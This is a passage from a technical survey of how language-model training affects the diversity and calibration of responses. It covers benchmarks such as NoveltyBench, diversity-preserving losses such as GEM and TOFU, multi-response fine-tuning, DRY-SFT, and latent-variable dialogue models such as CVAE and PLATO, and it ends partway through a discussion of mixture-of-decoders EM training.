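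Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tried to count differences in meaning instead. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They apply this rule with a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs, which agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs (an appendix gives 71%).

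The *distinct* score is the number of different answers among k samples, usually ten. It tracks diversity in a single context, which Distinct-n usually doesn't. The *utility* score adds quality:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × (uᵢ if answer i is new, otherwise 0)

Here uᵢ is an automatic judge's rating from 1 to 10, and p, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one. The fraction at the front keeps the maximum at 10.

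This formula assumes that the user wants variety. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different answers rated 3 scores 3. That's reasonable for riddles, but in the furnace example it would penalise the model that always wins. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether a model should resemble one person or a crowd. If asked repeatedly for the best car to buy, one person would keep giving the same answer, but a crowd would name many cars.

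In a test of 20 fine-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers in ten samples, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, the most of any model. But Llama's utility was 2.81, compared with 4.63 for Gemma 2 2B, which gave fewer different answers.

Another of their experiments separates diversity from coverage. They repeatedly asked three leading models for a different answer, keeping the earlier answers in the conversation. The models then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. So the models could produce many of the answers that rarely appeared in independent samples, and the measured lack of diversity came largely from how they distributed probability among answers.

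Zhang and colleagues partly blame maximum likelihood (cross-entropy) training, which they say inherently favours a single response per prompt. The proof in the previous section contradicts this claim. They also suggest that later training on preferred responses narrows the distribution, which is more plausible, since every model they tested had gone through some training of this kind.

### Training a model to be calibrated

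If a model covers the right responses but gives them the wrong probabilities, more training might correct the probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested this by prompting models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. The correct probabilities are then known exactly, unlike in conversation.

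The 12 models had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and had all been through instruction fine-tuning. The researchers trained them on 24 families of distribution, with two kinds of target:

- For soft targets, they listed the possible answers and worked out the correct probability of every next token. If the answers 10, 12 and 20 should have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is a token, then the first digit should be 1 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%.
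- For hard targets, they drew answers at random from the distribution and trained on each in the ordinary way, with 32 draws per prompt over the whole of training.

They then tested the models on 12 other families of distributions, drawing 1,000 numbers for each prompt and measuring how far the samples were from the target distribution. Both methods typically cut this error to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Adjusting the temperature of the original models didn't achieve the same combination of accurate probabilities and valid numbers.

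The hard-target runs used about ten times as many training updates as the soft-target runs. When the researchers gave soft-target training a similar number of updates on four of the models, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable at sampling numbers. Single sampled responses were therefore enough as training targets, though the models saw many of them for each prompt.

The training also changed answers to prompts that had nothing to do with mathematics. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally chose Wednesday 80% of the time. After either kind of training, it gave its most common answer about 40% of the time, still about twice the 20% that an even spread over five weekdays would give. When asked for a random city, Gemma-3-27B originally named one of four cities 74% of the time. Those cities' share fell to 15% after training with soft targets and 24% with hard ones.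 Across 102 such prompts, the share of different answers in 100 samples rose for 8 of the 12 models.

More diverse answers weren't always better. On NoveltyBench, soft-target training raised GPT-OSS-20B's distinct score from 5.07 to 8.56 but lowered its utility from 3.79 to 2.18. When asked for the best car of 2023, the hard-target version once recommended a "Honda Escape", which doesn't exist. Utility did rise for 8 of the 12 models.

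The clearest decline was in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the average score across the 12 models fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and 0.551 with hard ones. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-20B went from 62% correct to 2% or 3%, while Qwen3-14B went from 86% to 90% or 88%, a change too small to mean much on 100 questions. The researchers suggest that the training taught models to answer briefly without working through the steps. If so, the decline may come from the format of the training examples rather than from calibration itself.

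## How fine-tuning narrows the range, and training that preserves it

A model needs plenty of data to learn a distribution of responses when each prompt has only one, and fine-tuning is the stage with the least data. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured how fine-tuning changes a model's range. They trained six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for one pass through Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with one machine-written response each. Before and after training, they sampled ten responses to each of 129 short prompts and ten endings to each of 100 stories. They scored repetition with Self-BLEU, scaled from 0 to 100, and had a larger model rate quality from 0 to 5.

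For Mistral-12B, Self-BLEU on the short prompts rose from 12.7 to 44.5, and quality rose from 3.8 to 4.2. Repetition increased in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on the stories, where the original model kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of finishing the story.

Developers want some narrowing, since off-topic responses also count as variety. Alpaca's machine-written responses may also cover a narrower range than the web does, so even a model that matched them perfectly would be narrower. We can't tell from Self-BLEU alone whether the model is narrow because its training data was narrow or because it failed to learn the data's full range.

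### What one training step does

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the narrowing by following a single training step. A model scores every option and converts the scores into probabilities. When it trains on one recorded response with cross-entropy, that response's score rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other score falls in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a calibrated model of the furnace room trains on a recorded action in which a player put the coal in the furnace. The score for that action rises by 0.90 units, while the score for "west" falls by 0.45, "examine furnace" by 0.30 and "eat coal" by 0.15.

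With enough players, these changes cancel out. "West" gains 0.55 units from each of the 45% of players who choose it and loses 0.45 units from each of the other 55%, so on average it doesn't change. But if the dataset has only one player for this room, no other players' choices offset the changes, and the model ends up memorising that player's choice.

In an example from Li, Chen and colleagues, training on the sentence "I like coffee" makes "coffee" more probable and, as a side effect, "tea" less probable. They think this matters less in pre-training, where the data are vast, than in fine-tuning.

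Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two reasons why fine-tuning narrows a model's range of responses. One is ignorance, their term for the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. The other is forgetting, in which the model loses some of the variety it learned in pre-training.

### Changing the loss

If cross-entropy moves too much probability, a different loss could move less. Li, Chen and colleagues start from a rule that takes probability only from the currently most probable response, gives it to the recorded response, and stops once the recorded response is the most probable. At the furnace, small steps of this kind would leave "put coal in furnace", "west" and "examine furnace" with about 28% each and "eat coal" with 17%. The recorded action would then be level with the most probable alternatives, and the model would keep all the others, including "eat coal", which would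 be slightly more probable than before.

Their full method, called GEM, turns this rule into a loss:

L = −log p(target) + Σ p_β(x) log p(x)

Here p_β is the model's own distribution sharpened with a temperature β below 1, and training treats it as a constant. The second term pushes down the probability of responses the model already favours.

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that this loss produces the same updates as −β log p_β(target), which is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the sharpened distribution. GEM therefore fits the sharpened distribution to the data, and the developer then samples from the flatter, unsharpened one. If training ran to completion with β = 0.8, the furnace model would give "put coal in furnace" 12% and "eat coal" 17%, the same percentages as sampling from a calibrated model at a temperature of 1.25. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that fine-tuning stops well before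 training is complete, so GEM can still produce a different model than cross-entropy with a higher temperature would.

To deal with rare patterns, they borrowed focal loss from computer vision:

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability of the target. With a hard target, this multiplies the ordinary update by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

At γ = 3, a target that already has a probability of 90% gets 0.4% of the ordinary update, while one at 10% gets 129%. The model therefore spends little effort on responses it already predicts well. Their own loss, TOFU (for "tempered focal"), applies this multiplier to the GEM update:

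L = −g(p) β log p_β(target)

with γ = 3, β = 0.8 and g treated as a constant. The table shows Mistral-12B on the short prompts. The last row is another loss, λ-PR.

| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

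Every fine-tuned model in the table trained on the same data, with one response per prompt. TOFU prevented about three-quarters of the increase in repetition but lowered quality by 0.2 points. So even in fine-tuning, where Towle and Zhou's second premise is strongest, how much of the range a model loses depends heavily on the loss function as well as on the one-to-one format.

Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of GEM and focal loss as support for their two proposed causes. This is weak evidence, because both losses also make a model less confident, which would increase variety whatever the original cause. Their test also used a sampling temperature of 1 for every model, so it doesn't show how much variety the cross-entropy model would gain from a higher temperature.

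The added variety can help when a model gets several attempts at a task. Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with cross-entropy, then let each version make repeated attempts at each task. The GEM version scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained language models for mathematics on 100,000 worked solutions and gave them 16 attempts at each problem. On MinervaMath, a set of science problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 38.6% of the problems at least once when trained with TOFU, compared with 30.9% with cross-entropy. Its average success rate on a single attempt was slightly lower with TOFU, at 14.7% compared with 15.1%.

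TOFU may be less suitable for the second half of Towle and Zhou's method, where a student learns from its teacher's probabilities, which are soft targets. According to the TOFU paper, TOFU can be interpreted as a rescaling of cross-entropy only for hard targets, and its use in distillation is "tenuous".

Variety also matters if a developer plans to use reinforcement learning afterwards, because that method can only reward responses the model tries. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages variety during fine-tuning only at tokens where there is room for alternatives. After reinforcement learning, the two models fine-tuned this way scored on average 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematical benchmarks than models first fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

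### Why λ-PR looks so bad

λ-PR got the best variety score in the table by far, but its quality score was half that of TOFU. On NoveltyBench it averaged 9.5 different answers out of ten, with a utility of only 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Klypa and Cherednichenko considered it unusable and left it out of some of their later tests.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues designed λ-PR in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) because raising the temperature often fails to increase coverage. In most contexts only a few tokens are valid, so a higher temperature makes some rare valid responses more likely, but also a huge number of invalid ones.

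The furnace example shows the effect if we add 1,000 meaningless commands that share 1% of the probability and scale down the probabilities of the four real actions to total 99%.

| Temperature | "put coal in furnace" | Meaningless commands, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 7% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 62% |

The probability of the winning move rises at first, then falls below its starting value. Verine and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a theoretical model of text generation. They conclude that developers should train for coverage and then *lower* the temperature to recover quality. λ-PR trains for coverage by skipping tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and it gives less weight to very improbable ones.

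Klypa and Cherednichenko's test at temperature 1 therefore omits the second part of the recipe, so λ-PR's poor quality there doesn't show that the recipe fails. Their results on math problems give the general approach some support: TOFU solved more problems within 16 attempts than cross-entropy did, even though they sampled TOFU at a temperature of 0.3 and cross-entropy at 1.

### Training on several responses

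The other option is to keep cross-entropy and change the data so that each prompt has several responses. Zhao and Kawahara (2020) tried this with DailyDialog in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the conversations, used it to generate up to 100 replies to each context, and trained a smaller model on those replies instead of the recorded reply.

On real conversations, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) fell from 35.1 with one generated reply per context to 21.2 with 20, and then only to 20.9 with 100. People judged 68.5% of the replies sensible when the model had trained on 100 generated replies per context, compared with 59.5% when it had trained on the single recorded reply. Part of that gain may have come from GPT-2's better writing, since one generated reply per context already raised an automatic rating of the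 replies from 3.42 to 3.61 out of 5. The rating reached 3.89 with 100.

Zhao and Kawahara also tried weighting each generated reply by GPT-2's probability for it, which made the results worse. Sampled replies already occur in proportion to their probability, so these weights count that probability twice and have the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

Amin and colleagues worked out when extra responses are worth having. When a fixed model's loss is measured on N prompts with K responses each, the average loss differs from its true value by chance, because some prompts are harder than others and some responses to the same prompt are less probable than others. V_between is the variance of each prompt's average loss across prompts, and V_within is the typical variance of the loss among responses to the same prompt.

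Averaging K responses to one prompt gives a figure with variance V_between + V_within/K, because the extra responses do nothing about the choice of prompt. Averaging over N independent prompts then divides everything by N:

variance = V_between/N + V_within/(NK)

As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays put. Only more prompts can reduce it.

Now suppose that a prompt costs C_p, a response costs C_r, and the budget is B = N(C_p + K C_r). Substituting N = B/(C_p + K C_r) and multiplying out gives

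B × variance = V_between C_p + V_within C_r + V_between C_r K + V_within C_p/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, that is, where V_between C_r = V_within C_p/K². The best number of responses is therefore

K* = √[(V_within/V_between) × (C_p/C_r)].

Amin and colleagues estimated a variance ratio of 0.751 for an instruction dataset called Gold. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the optimal number of responses per prompt, K*, is √7.51, or about 2.74. The best whole number is three, which gives a variance about 16% lower than one response per prompt on the same budget. Two responses per prompt are better than one only if the variance ratio is more than 2C_r/C_p, which is 0.2 at these costs.

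In a simulation with a known true distribution, the formula predicted a best K of about 5.3, and the lowest test loss came at a K of 6 to 8.

### Results on four datasets

Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets with either one or two randomly chosen responses per prompt, and compared the loss on held-out responses. The table again gives K* for a cost ratio of 10.

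| Dataset | V_within/V_between | K* | Loss with one response | Loss with two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.102 | 3.32 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 2.74 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.17 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 1.10 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with high ratios gained the most, as the theory predicts, although there are only four datasets and the bottom two are in the wrong order. The comparison doesn't test the budget rule, because the two-response models were trained on the same number of prompts and twice as many responses. Under that rule, the money for UltraFeedback and Nectar would be better spent on more prompts.

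Dialogue has the lowest ratio, which is surprising because conversation is supposed to be especially one-to-many. One possible reason is that V_within measures how much the *loss* varies, not how much the responses differ. If players at the furnace chose each of the four actions 25% of the time, a calibrated model would have a loss of 1.39 on every one and V_within would be zero, even though the actions are different. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that a context has few valid responses.

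Adding more training responses per prompt kept lowering the loss on Gold, which reached 1.441 with 16. The loss also fell steadily for six other models. But the outputs didn't become more varied. The average difference in meaning among 16 samples fell from 0.301 with one training response per prompt to 0.287 with 16. More responses gave the model a better estimate of the distribution behind the data, and that distribution needn't be broader than what the model produced before.

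Varied responses are not necessarily good, and a model that learns everything in a dataset also learns its faults. Amin and colleagues note that small, weak models wrote Gold's responses. As the number of responses per prompt rose from one to 16, the loss fell, but so did a separate reward model's score for the best of 16 samples, from 10.63 to 8.30.

### When paraphrases do the same job

Amin and colleagues also tested their claim that near-duplicate prompts can substitute for several responses to the same prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,000 tasks, each with four versions of the prompt and four responses to each version. They then trained models on different parts of this set.

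| Training data for each task | Loss |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four responses | 1.622 |
| Four prompts, one response each, all different | 1.616 |
| Four prompts, one response each, all similar | 1.630 |
| Four prompts, four responses each | 1.566 |

Four versions of a prompt with different responses worked about as well as four responses to a single version. Paraphrases with similar responses achieved 0.061 of the 0.075 improvement, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having more examples or more wordings of the prompt. These results don't support as strong a conclusion as Amin and colleagues draw, that paraphrases help only when they come with different responses.

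The versions weren't always true paraphrases either. In one task about counting the ways to climb a staircase, each of the four versions asks for a different algorithm. A model that learns to answer those four prompts differently has learned to follow instructions, but it hasn't learned that one prompt has four valid answers.

### Which responses to keep

Developers often generate a large pool of responses and keep only some for training. A random selection preserves the pool's distribution on average, but a small one can miss a rare kind of response. For example, a random selection of four players at the furnace has a 66% chance of including nobody who made the winning move.

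Another common choice is to keep the responses with the highest reward. Amin and colleagues proved that this can eliminate valid kinds of response, and that a larger pool makes the problem worse. Suppose half the candidates are of kind A and half of kind B, and a B's chance of reaching any high reward is the square of an A's. In a pool of 100, if the threshold is set so that 10% of the As pass, about five As and 0.5 Bs pass on average. In a pool of 10,000, if the threshold is set so that 0.1% of the As pass, about five As still pass but only 0.005 Bs, so the top five responses would almost never include a B.

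The Bs may be perfectly good responses. They may even have the higher *average* reward, because only the top end of the range counts.

Amin and colleagues also tried choosing responses for their variety. Their procedure picks one response at a time so that every candidate in the pool soon has a similar one among those picked. Another version weights this choice by reward. The table compares models trained on 16 responses per prompt from Gold's pools of 64. Coverage here is the average similarity between each held-out response and the closest of the model's 16 samples.

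| Responses kept | Loss | Best reward in 16 samples | Coverage | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.441 | 8.30 | 0.803 | 0.287 |
| Highest reward | 1.483 | 11.15 | 0.796 | 0.240 |
| Most varied | 1.446 | 8.43 | 0.805 | 0.333 |
| Varied and high reward | 1.449 | 9.28 | 0.807 | 0.286 |

Random selection fitted the data best, and selection by reward gave the best-rated outputs but the least variety. The differences in coverage are small. The procedures that select for variety also depend on a general measure of similarity in meaning. Amin and colleagues warn that this measure may not work for code, where two programs can look different but use the same algorithm.

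Keeping only the highest-reward responses can be a mistake, depending on the aim. On CodeContests, models trained on two responses per problem solved 19% of the 100 test problems within 16 attempts when the responses were the two best, and 17% when they were random, a difference of two problems. In the furnace example, a developer who rewards progress in the game would be glad to lose "eat coal". But Towle and Zhou want the teacher to learn the whole range before anyone chooses, so selecting by reward at this stage would be too early.

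### Training on answers that avoid each other

Random selection can't add variety that the pool lacks. If the pool comes from a model whose range has already narrowed, its responses may be nearly identical. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) address this with DRY-SFT, which shows the model its earlier answers when it generates new ones, as the NoveltyBench experiments did.

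The method has two stages:

1. For each programming problem, the model writes five solutions in a row. Each time, the prompt contains all the earlier solutions and asks for a different approach.
2. The developer removes the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on each solution as though it were an independent answer to the original problem.

The method uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, with no reward or check for correctness, and deliberately gives up calibration to gain coverage. For example, a player at the furnace who had to choose four different actions in a row would take each of the four available actions once. Each action would then have a 25% share in the training data, up from 10% for "put coal in furnace" and 15% for "eat coal".

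Fithian and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three sets of programming problems, drawing 200 samples per problem.

| Problems | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 100 attempts, before | 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The new model solved fewer problems than the original when given one attempt, especially on DS-1000, but more when given two or three. Across the three sets, the original model failed all 200 attempts at each of 600 problems. The new model solved 244 of these, and failed on only 37 that the original had solved.

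The most informative comparison is with a control model trained on five independently generated solutions per problem. Its results at 100 attempts changed by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. This model was also trained on several responses to each prompt, so the improvement came from the differences between responses rather than their number. P-SFT, an earlier method that puts a random number before each training prompt, did little better with the same solutions.

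The new solutions also differed in structure. Fithian and colleagues measured the difference between correct programs on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing their syntax trees, which ignore superficial changes such as variable names. The average difference on HumanEval+ rose from 0.072 to 0.264. On the same problems, raising the original model's temperature to 2.6 increased the difference to only 0.175, although its success rate in 100 attempts reached 91.0%, close enough to DRY-SFT's 96.0% that the error ranges overlap.

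The models in the main experiment were trained and tested on the same problems. The gains persisted when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each problem set and tested on the other half. On the unseen half of MBPP+, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.1% to 88.1%. A model trained on HumanEval+ did almost as well on MBPP+ as one trained on MBPP+. However, the experiments cover only programming, where tests can pick out a correct answer from a hundred.

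The method works best on models that have narrowed a lot. Among nine models, the variety of the original model's programs explained 65% of the differences in benefit. The six least varied models gained 2.8 to 21.5 points at 100 attempts, while models that were already varied didn't benefit.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use a similar chain of answers to help detect false answers. Developers can detect some of these by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree, but this fails when the model repeats the same mistake. So they trained models on several wordings of the same correct answer. For Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the chance that a wrong answer showed more disagreement than a right one rose from 0.778 to 0.807 after this training, compared with 0.775 after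 ordinary fine-tuning. On another set of questions, ordinary fine-tuning did better.

The DRY-SFT experiments also include a small test of how much bad responses matter when a model learns a wide range of responses. Many of the solutions in the training data were wrong, including 72% of those in one DS-1000 experiment. When Fithian and colleagues removed the failing programs and trained again, success on a single attempt improved by 1.1 to 2.0 points across the three sets. At 100 attempts, the filter made no clear difference on HumanEval+ or MBPP+, but it added 3.2 points on DS-1000, where it had removed the most.

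## Latent variables that let one context yield several distinct responses

A model holds all the responses it trains on in one distribution, so a developer who wants the winning move at the furnace can only sample until it appears. The third premise is that a latent variable z can represent the full range of responses. If z also sorts them into kinds, the developer could fix z at one value to get one kind of response.

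### Splitting the furnace by intent

Suppose z is the player's intent, and players reach the furnace with one of three. The percentages are again invented.

| Intent | Share of players | west | examine furnace | eat coal | put coal in furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| explore | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| mess about | 20% | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| solve the puzzle | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 50% |

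The response distribution is the average of the three rows, weighted by the share of players:

p(x|c) = Σ p(z|c) p(x|c,z),

where the sum is over the values of z. For "put coal in furnace" this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and the other actions come to the familiar 45, 30 and 15%. The latent variable leaves the overall distribution as it was and only divides it up. But greedy decoding now gives "west", "eat coal" or "put coal in furnace", depending on the intent, where an ordinary model would always give "west". It never gives "examine furnace", which isn't the top choice for any intent.

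The dataset records what players typed but not what they intended, so a model has to infer the rows. Many different tables fit the same data. If all three rows were 45, 30, 15 and 10%, their average would still match the data, but knowing the intent would not help predict the action.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Zhao and colleagues, whose measures of precision and recall appeared earlier, built their dialogue model from three networks:

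- The prior network predicts z from the context alone, p(z|c).
- The recognition network infers z from the context and the recorded reply together, q(z|x,c).
- The decoder generates the reply from the context and z, p(x|c,z).

In this model, the latent variable z is a list of 200 numbers. The prior and recognition networks each output a mean and a spread for every number, and the program draws z by adding random noise of that spread to the mean. During training, z comes from the recognition network, which takes the recorded reply as input, and the decoder learns to reproduce that reply. When the model is used, there is no recorded reply, so z comes from the prior network.

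Calculating p(x|c) exactly would mean summing over every possible z, which isn't feasible with 200 continuous numbers. Training therefore maximises a lower bound:

log p(x|c) ≥ E[log p(x|c,z)] − KL(q(z|x,c)‖p(z|c)),

where E is the average over values of z from the recognition network. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the reply. The second is a penalty that grows as the recognition network's z becomes harder to predict from the context. The two sides are equal when the recognition network infers z perfectly.

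At the furnace, only players who want to solve the puzzle put the coal in, so perfect inference assigns that action entirely to "solve the puzzle". The decoder's loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats. The prior network gave this intent a probability of 20%, so the penalty is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. The total is 2.30 nats, the same loss that a calibrated model without a latent variable has on this action.

### The penalty charges for information

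To see what the penalty does overall, average it over all the responses to one context. Let q(z|c) = Σ p(x|c) q(z|x,c) be the mix of z values that the recognition network produces for that context. Dividing and multiplying by q(z|c) inside the logarithm splits the average penalty in two:

Σ p(x|c) KL(q(z|x,c)‖p(z|c)) = Σ p(x|c) q(z|x,c) log [q(z|x,c) / q(z|c)] + Σ q(z|c) log [q(z|c) / p(z|c)].

The first term on the right is the mutual information between z and the response, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term measures the mismatch between the values of z that occur and those the prior network predicts. Neither can be negative, so the penalty reaches zero only if z carries no information about the response.

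With perfect inference in the furnace example, the mismatch is zero and the average penalty is 0.54 nats. Knowing the intent cuts the decoder's average loss from 1.24 to 0.69, a reduction that is also 0.54 before rounding. So if the decoder could match the distribution without z, an informative z doesn't lower the total loss. Real inference is imperfect, so using z then makes the total worse. The total is even worse early in training, because the decoder hasn't yet learned to use z, and the information adds to the penalty without reducing the decoder's loss.

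The likely result is posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores z and the recognition network learns to give the same output as the prior network. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this collapse and two remedies on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, without giving the model any context.

*KL annealing* multiplies the penalty by a weight that rises from 0 to 1, here over the first 5,000 batches of training, so that the decoder can learn to use z while the penalty is small. The *bag-of-words loss* adds a task in which the model predicts the words of the sentence, in no particular order, from z (and the context, if there is one). An ordinary decoder can often guess the next word from the earlier words of the sentence. In the added task the model doesn't see those words, so z has to supply the information.

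| Training | KL cost | Perplexity when reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 122.0 |
| KL annealing | 2.02 | 111.5 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 7.41 | 97.7 |
| Both | 15.94 | 73.0 |

The standard model made almost no use of the latent variable z. Annealing the KL weight alone helped only if training stopped early, because the model went back to ignoring z once the weight reached 1. Adding the bag-of-words loss kept z informative.

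The lower perplexity doesn't show that the model predicts text better, because the decoder reproduces each sentence using a z that the recognition network computed from that same sentence. Going from 122.0 to 73.0 reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.51 nats per word, while the KL term rises by 15.9 nats. If the KL term is measured per sentence, as is usual, the reduction outweighs the rise only in sentences longer than about 31 words, and Penn Treebank sentences average a little over 20. By the lower bound, the model with both remedies fits the text slightly worse than the one that doesn't use z, but its z now carries information about the sentence.

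### Results on telephone conversations

For dialogue, Zhao and colleagues used both remedies and trained on about 208,000 examples from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on 70 set topics. They compared three models. The baseline had no latent variable and sampled its replies word by word. The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) sampled z and then decoded greedily, so all its variety came from z. A "knowledge-guided" version of the CVAE also learned to predict the reply's dialogue act from z and the context, and passed it to the decoder. A classifier with 77.3% accuracy provided the dialogue act labels.

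| Measure | Baseline | CVAE | Knowledge-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 precision | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.262 |
| BLEU-4 recall | 0.215 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Dialogue-act precision | 0.736 | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Dialogue-act recall | 0.514 | 0.604 | 0.598 |

Both latent-variable models covered more of the known good replies than the baseline did, and the gain was largest for contexts where those replies included many dialogue acts. When one caller asked whether people in Georgia did much recycling, the baseline's samples included "well I'm a graduate student and have two kids". One of the knowledge-guided model's replies was a request to repeat the question, and another was about kerbside collection.

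This is better evidence for a latent variable than a comparison with beam search would be, because the baseline also used sampling. But about two-fifths of the improvement in BLEU-4 recall appeared only with the addition of dialogue-act labels, which give the model some of the kinds of reply. The baseline was a small recurrent network, so its narrower coverage is weak evidence of what a large modern model would miss.

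### Twenty values and a scorer

A developer can't try every value of a continuous z, as they could with a short list of discrete values. Discrete latent variables are also easier to interpret, according to *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation* (2026). In *PLATO*, Bao, He and colleagues (2019) gave z 20 possible values, each meant to represent a different conversational intent, and let the model learn what those intents were.

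PLATO is a transformer that takes the value of z as an extra token in front of the conversation. It processes each training example twice. On the first pass, it reads the context and the reply and estimates which of the 20 values fits. On the second, it receives a value drawn from that estimate and learns to generate the reply. Bao and colleagues pre-trained it this way on 8.3 million examples from Twitter and Reddit.

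The training loss combines ordinary cross-entropy, the bag-of-words loss and a loss for telling the real reply from a randomly chosen one. It has no KL term, so it does not penalise an informative z. But z has only 20 possible values, so it can carry at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of information.

At inference, the model generates one candidate reply for each value of the latent variable, scores the candidates using what it learned from the third task, and outputs the one that seems most coherent with the context. The candidates aren't calibrated to how often each intent occurs, because there is no prior network and a rare intent gets one candidate just as a common one does. This is an advantage for a developer looking for a rare desirable response.

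Crowd workers rated replies to 100 contexts each from DailyDialog and Persona-Chat on a scale from 0 to 2. In Persona-Chat, each speaker has a short written profile to talk about.

| Dataset | Version | Coherence | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | without z | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Persona-Chat | with z | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| DailyDialog | without z | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
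| DailyDialog | with z | 1.57 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

The overall improvement is clear on Persona-Chat, but on DailyDialog it totals four points across 100 replies. Bao and colleagues noticed that PLATO's replies to Persona-Chat drew on different facts from the profile, which may be why z helped more there. The version with z also chooses the best of 20 candidates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the latent variable. To isolate it, the version without z should also sample 20 replies and choose among them with the same scorer.

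How the response is selected seems to matter a great deal. On a third dataset, of questions about videos, PLATO's answers had a BLEU-4 score of 0.689 when Bao and colleagues picked the candidate closest to the reference answers, and 0.435 when the model's own scorer made the selection. Some of that gap comes from having 20 chances to match a reference by luck, but it also suggests that the candidates often included good answers that the scorer didn't select.

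A coherence score doesn't show which response is desirable, either. Given a headline about the presidential race, PLATO produced "i will be voting for hillary" from one value of z and a declaration for Trump from another, and both are coherent. Real players did reply "Eat coal", so a scorer trained to distinguish real replies from random ones has no basis for rejecting it.

### Several decoders with equal shares

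A discrete z can also specify which of several decoders to use. In *An Equal-Size Hard EM Algorithm for Diverse Dialogue Generation*, Wen, Hao and colleagues (2022) built ten decoders from one small language model by adding ten sets of adapters, which are thin trainable layers in an otherwise frozen network.

The standard method for training such a mixture is expectation–maximisation, or EM, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each decoder k is to be the source of each recorded reply. If all the decoders are equally likely beforehand, this is

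Q(k) = p(x|c,k) / Σ p(x|c,j),

with the sum over all the decoders j. The second step trains the decoders according to those estimates. Both usual versions fail here, in opposite ways.

Soft EM trains every decoder on every reply, weighted in proportion to Q. The ten decoders start out nearly identical, so each gets about a tenth of the weight on every example, and they stay nearly identical. Hard EM gives each reply only to the decoder with the highest Q. A decoder that happens to start slightly ahead then receives more replies, improves, and receives still more, while the rest get nothing to train on. On posts and replies from Weibo, a Chinese social network, only one of the ten decoders was properly trained.

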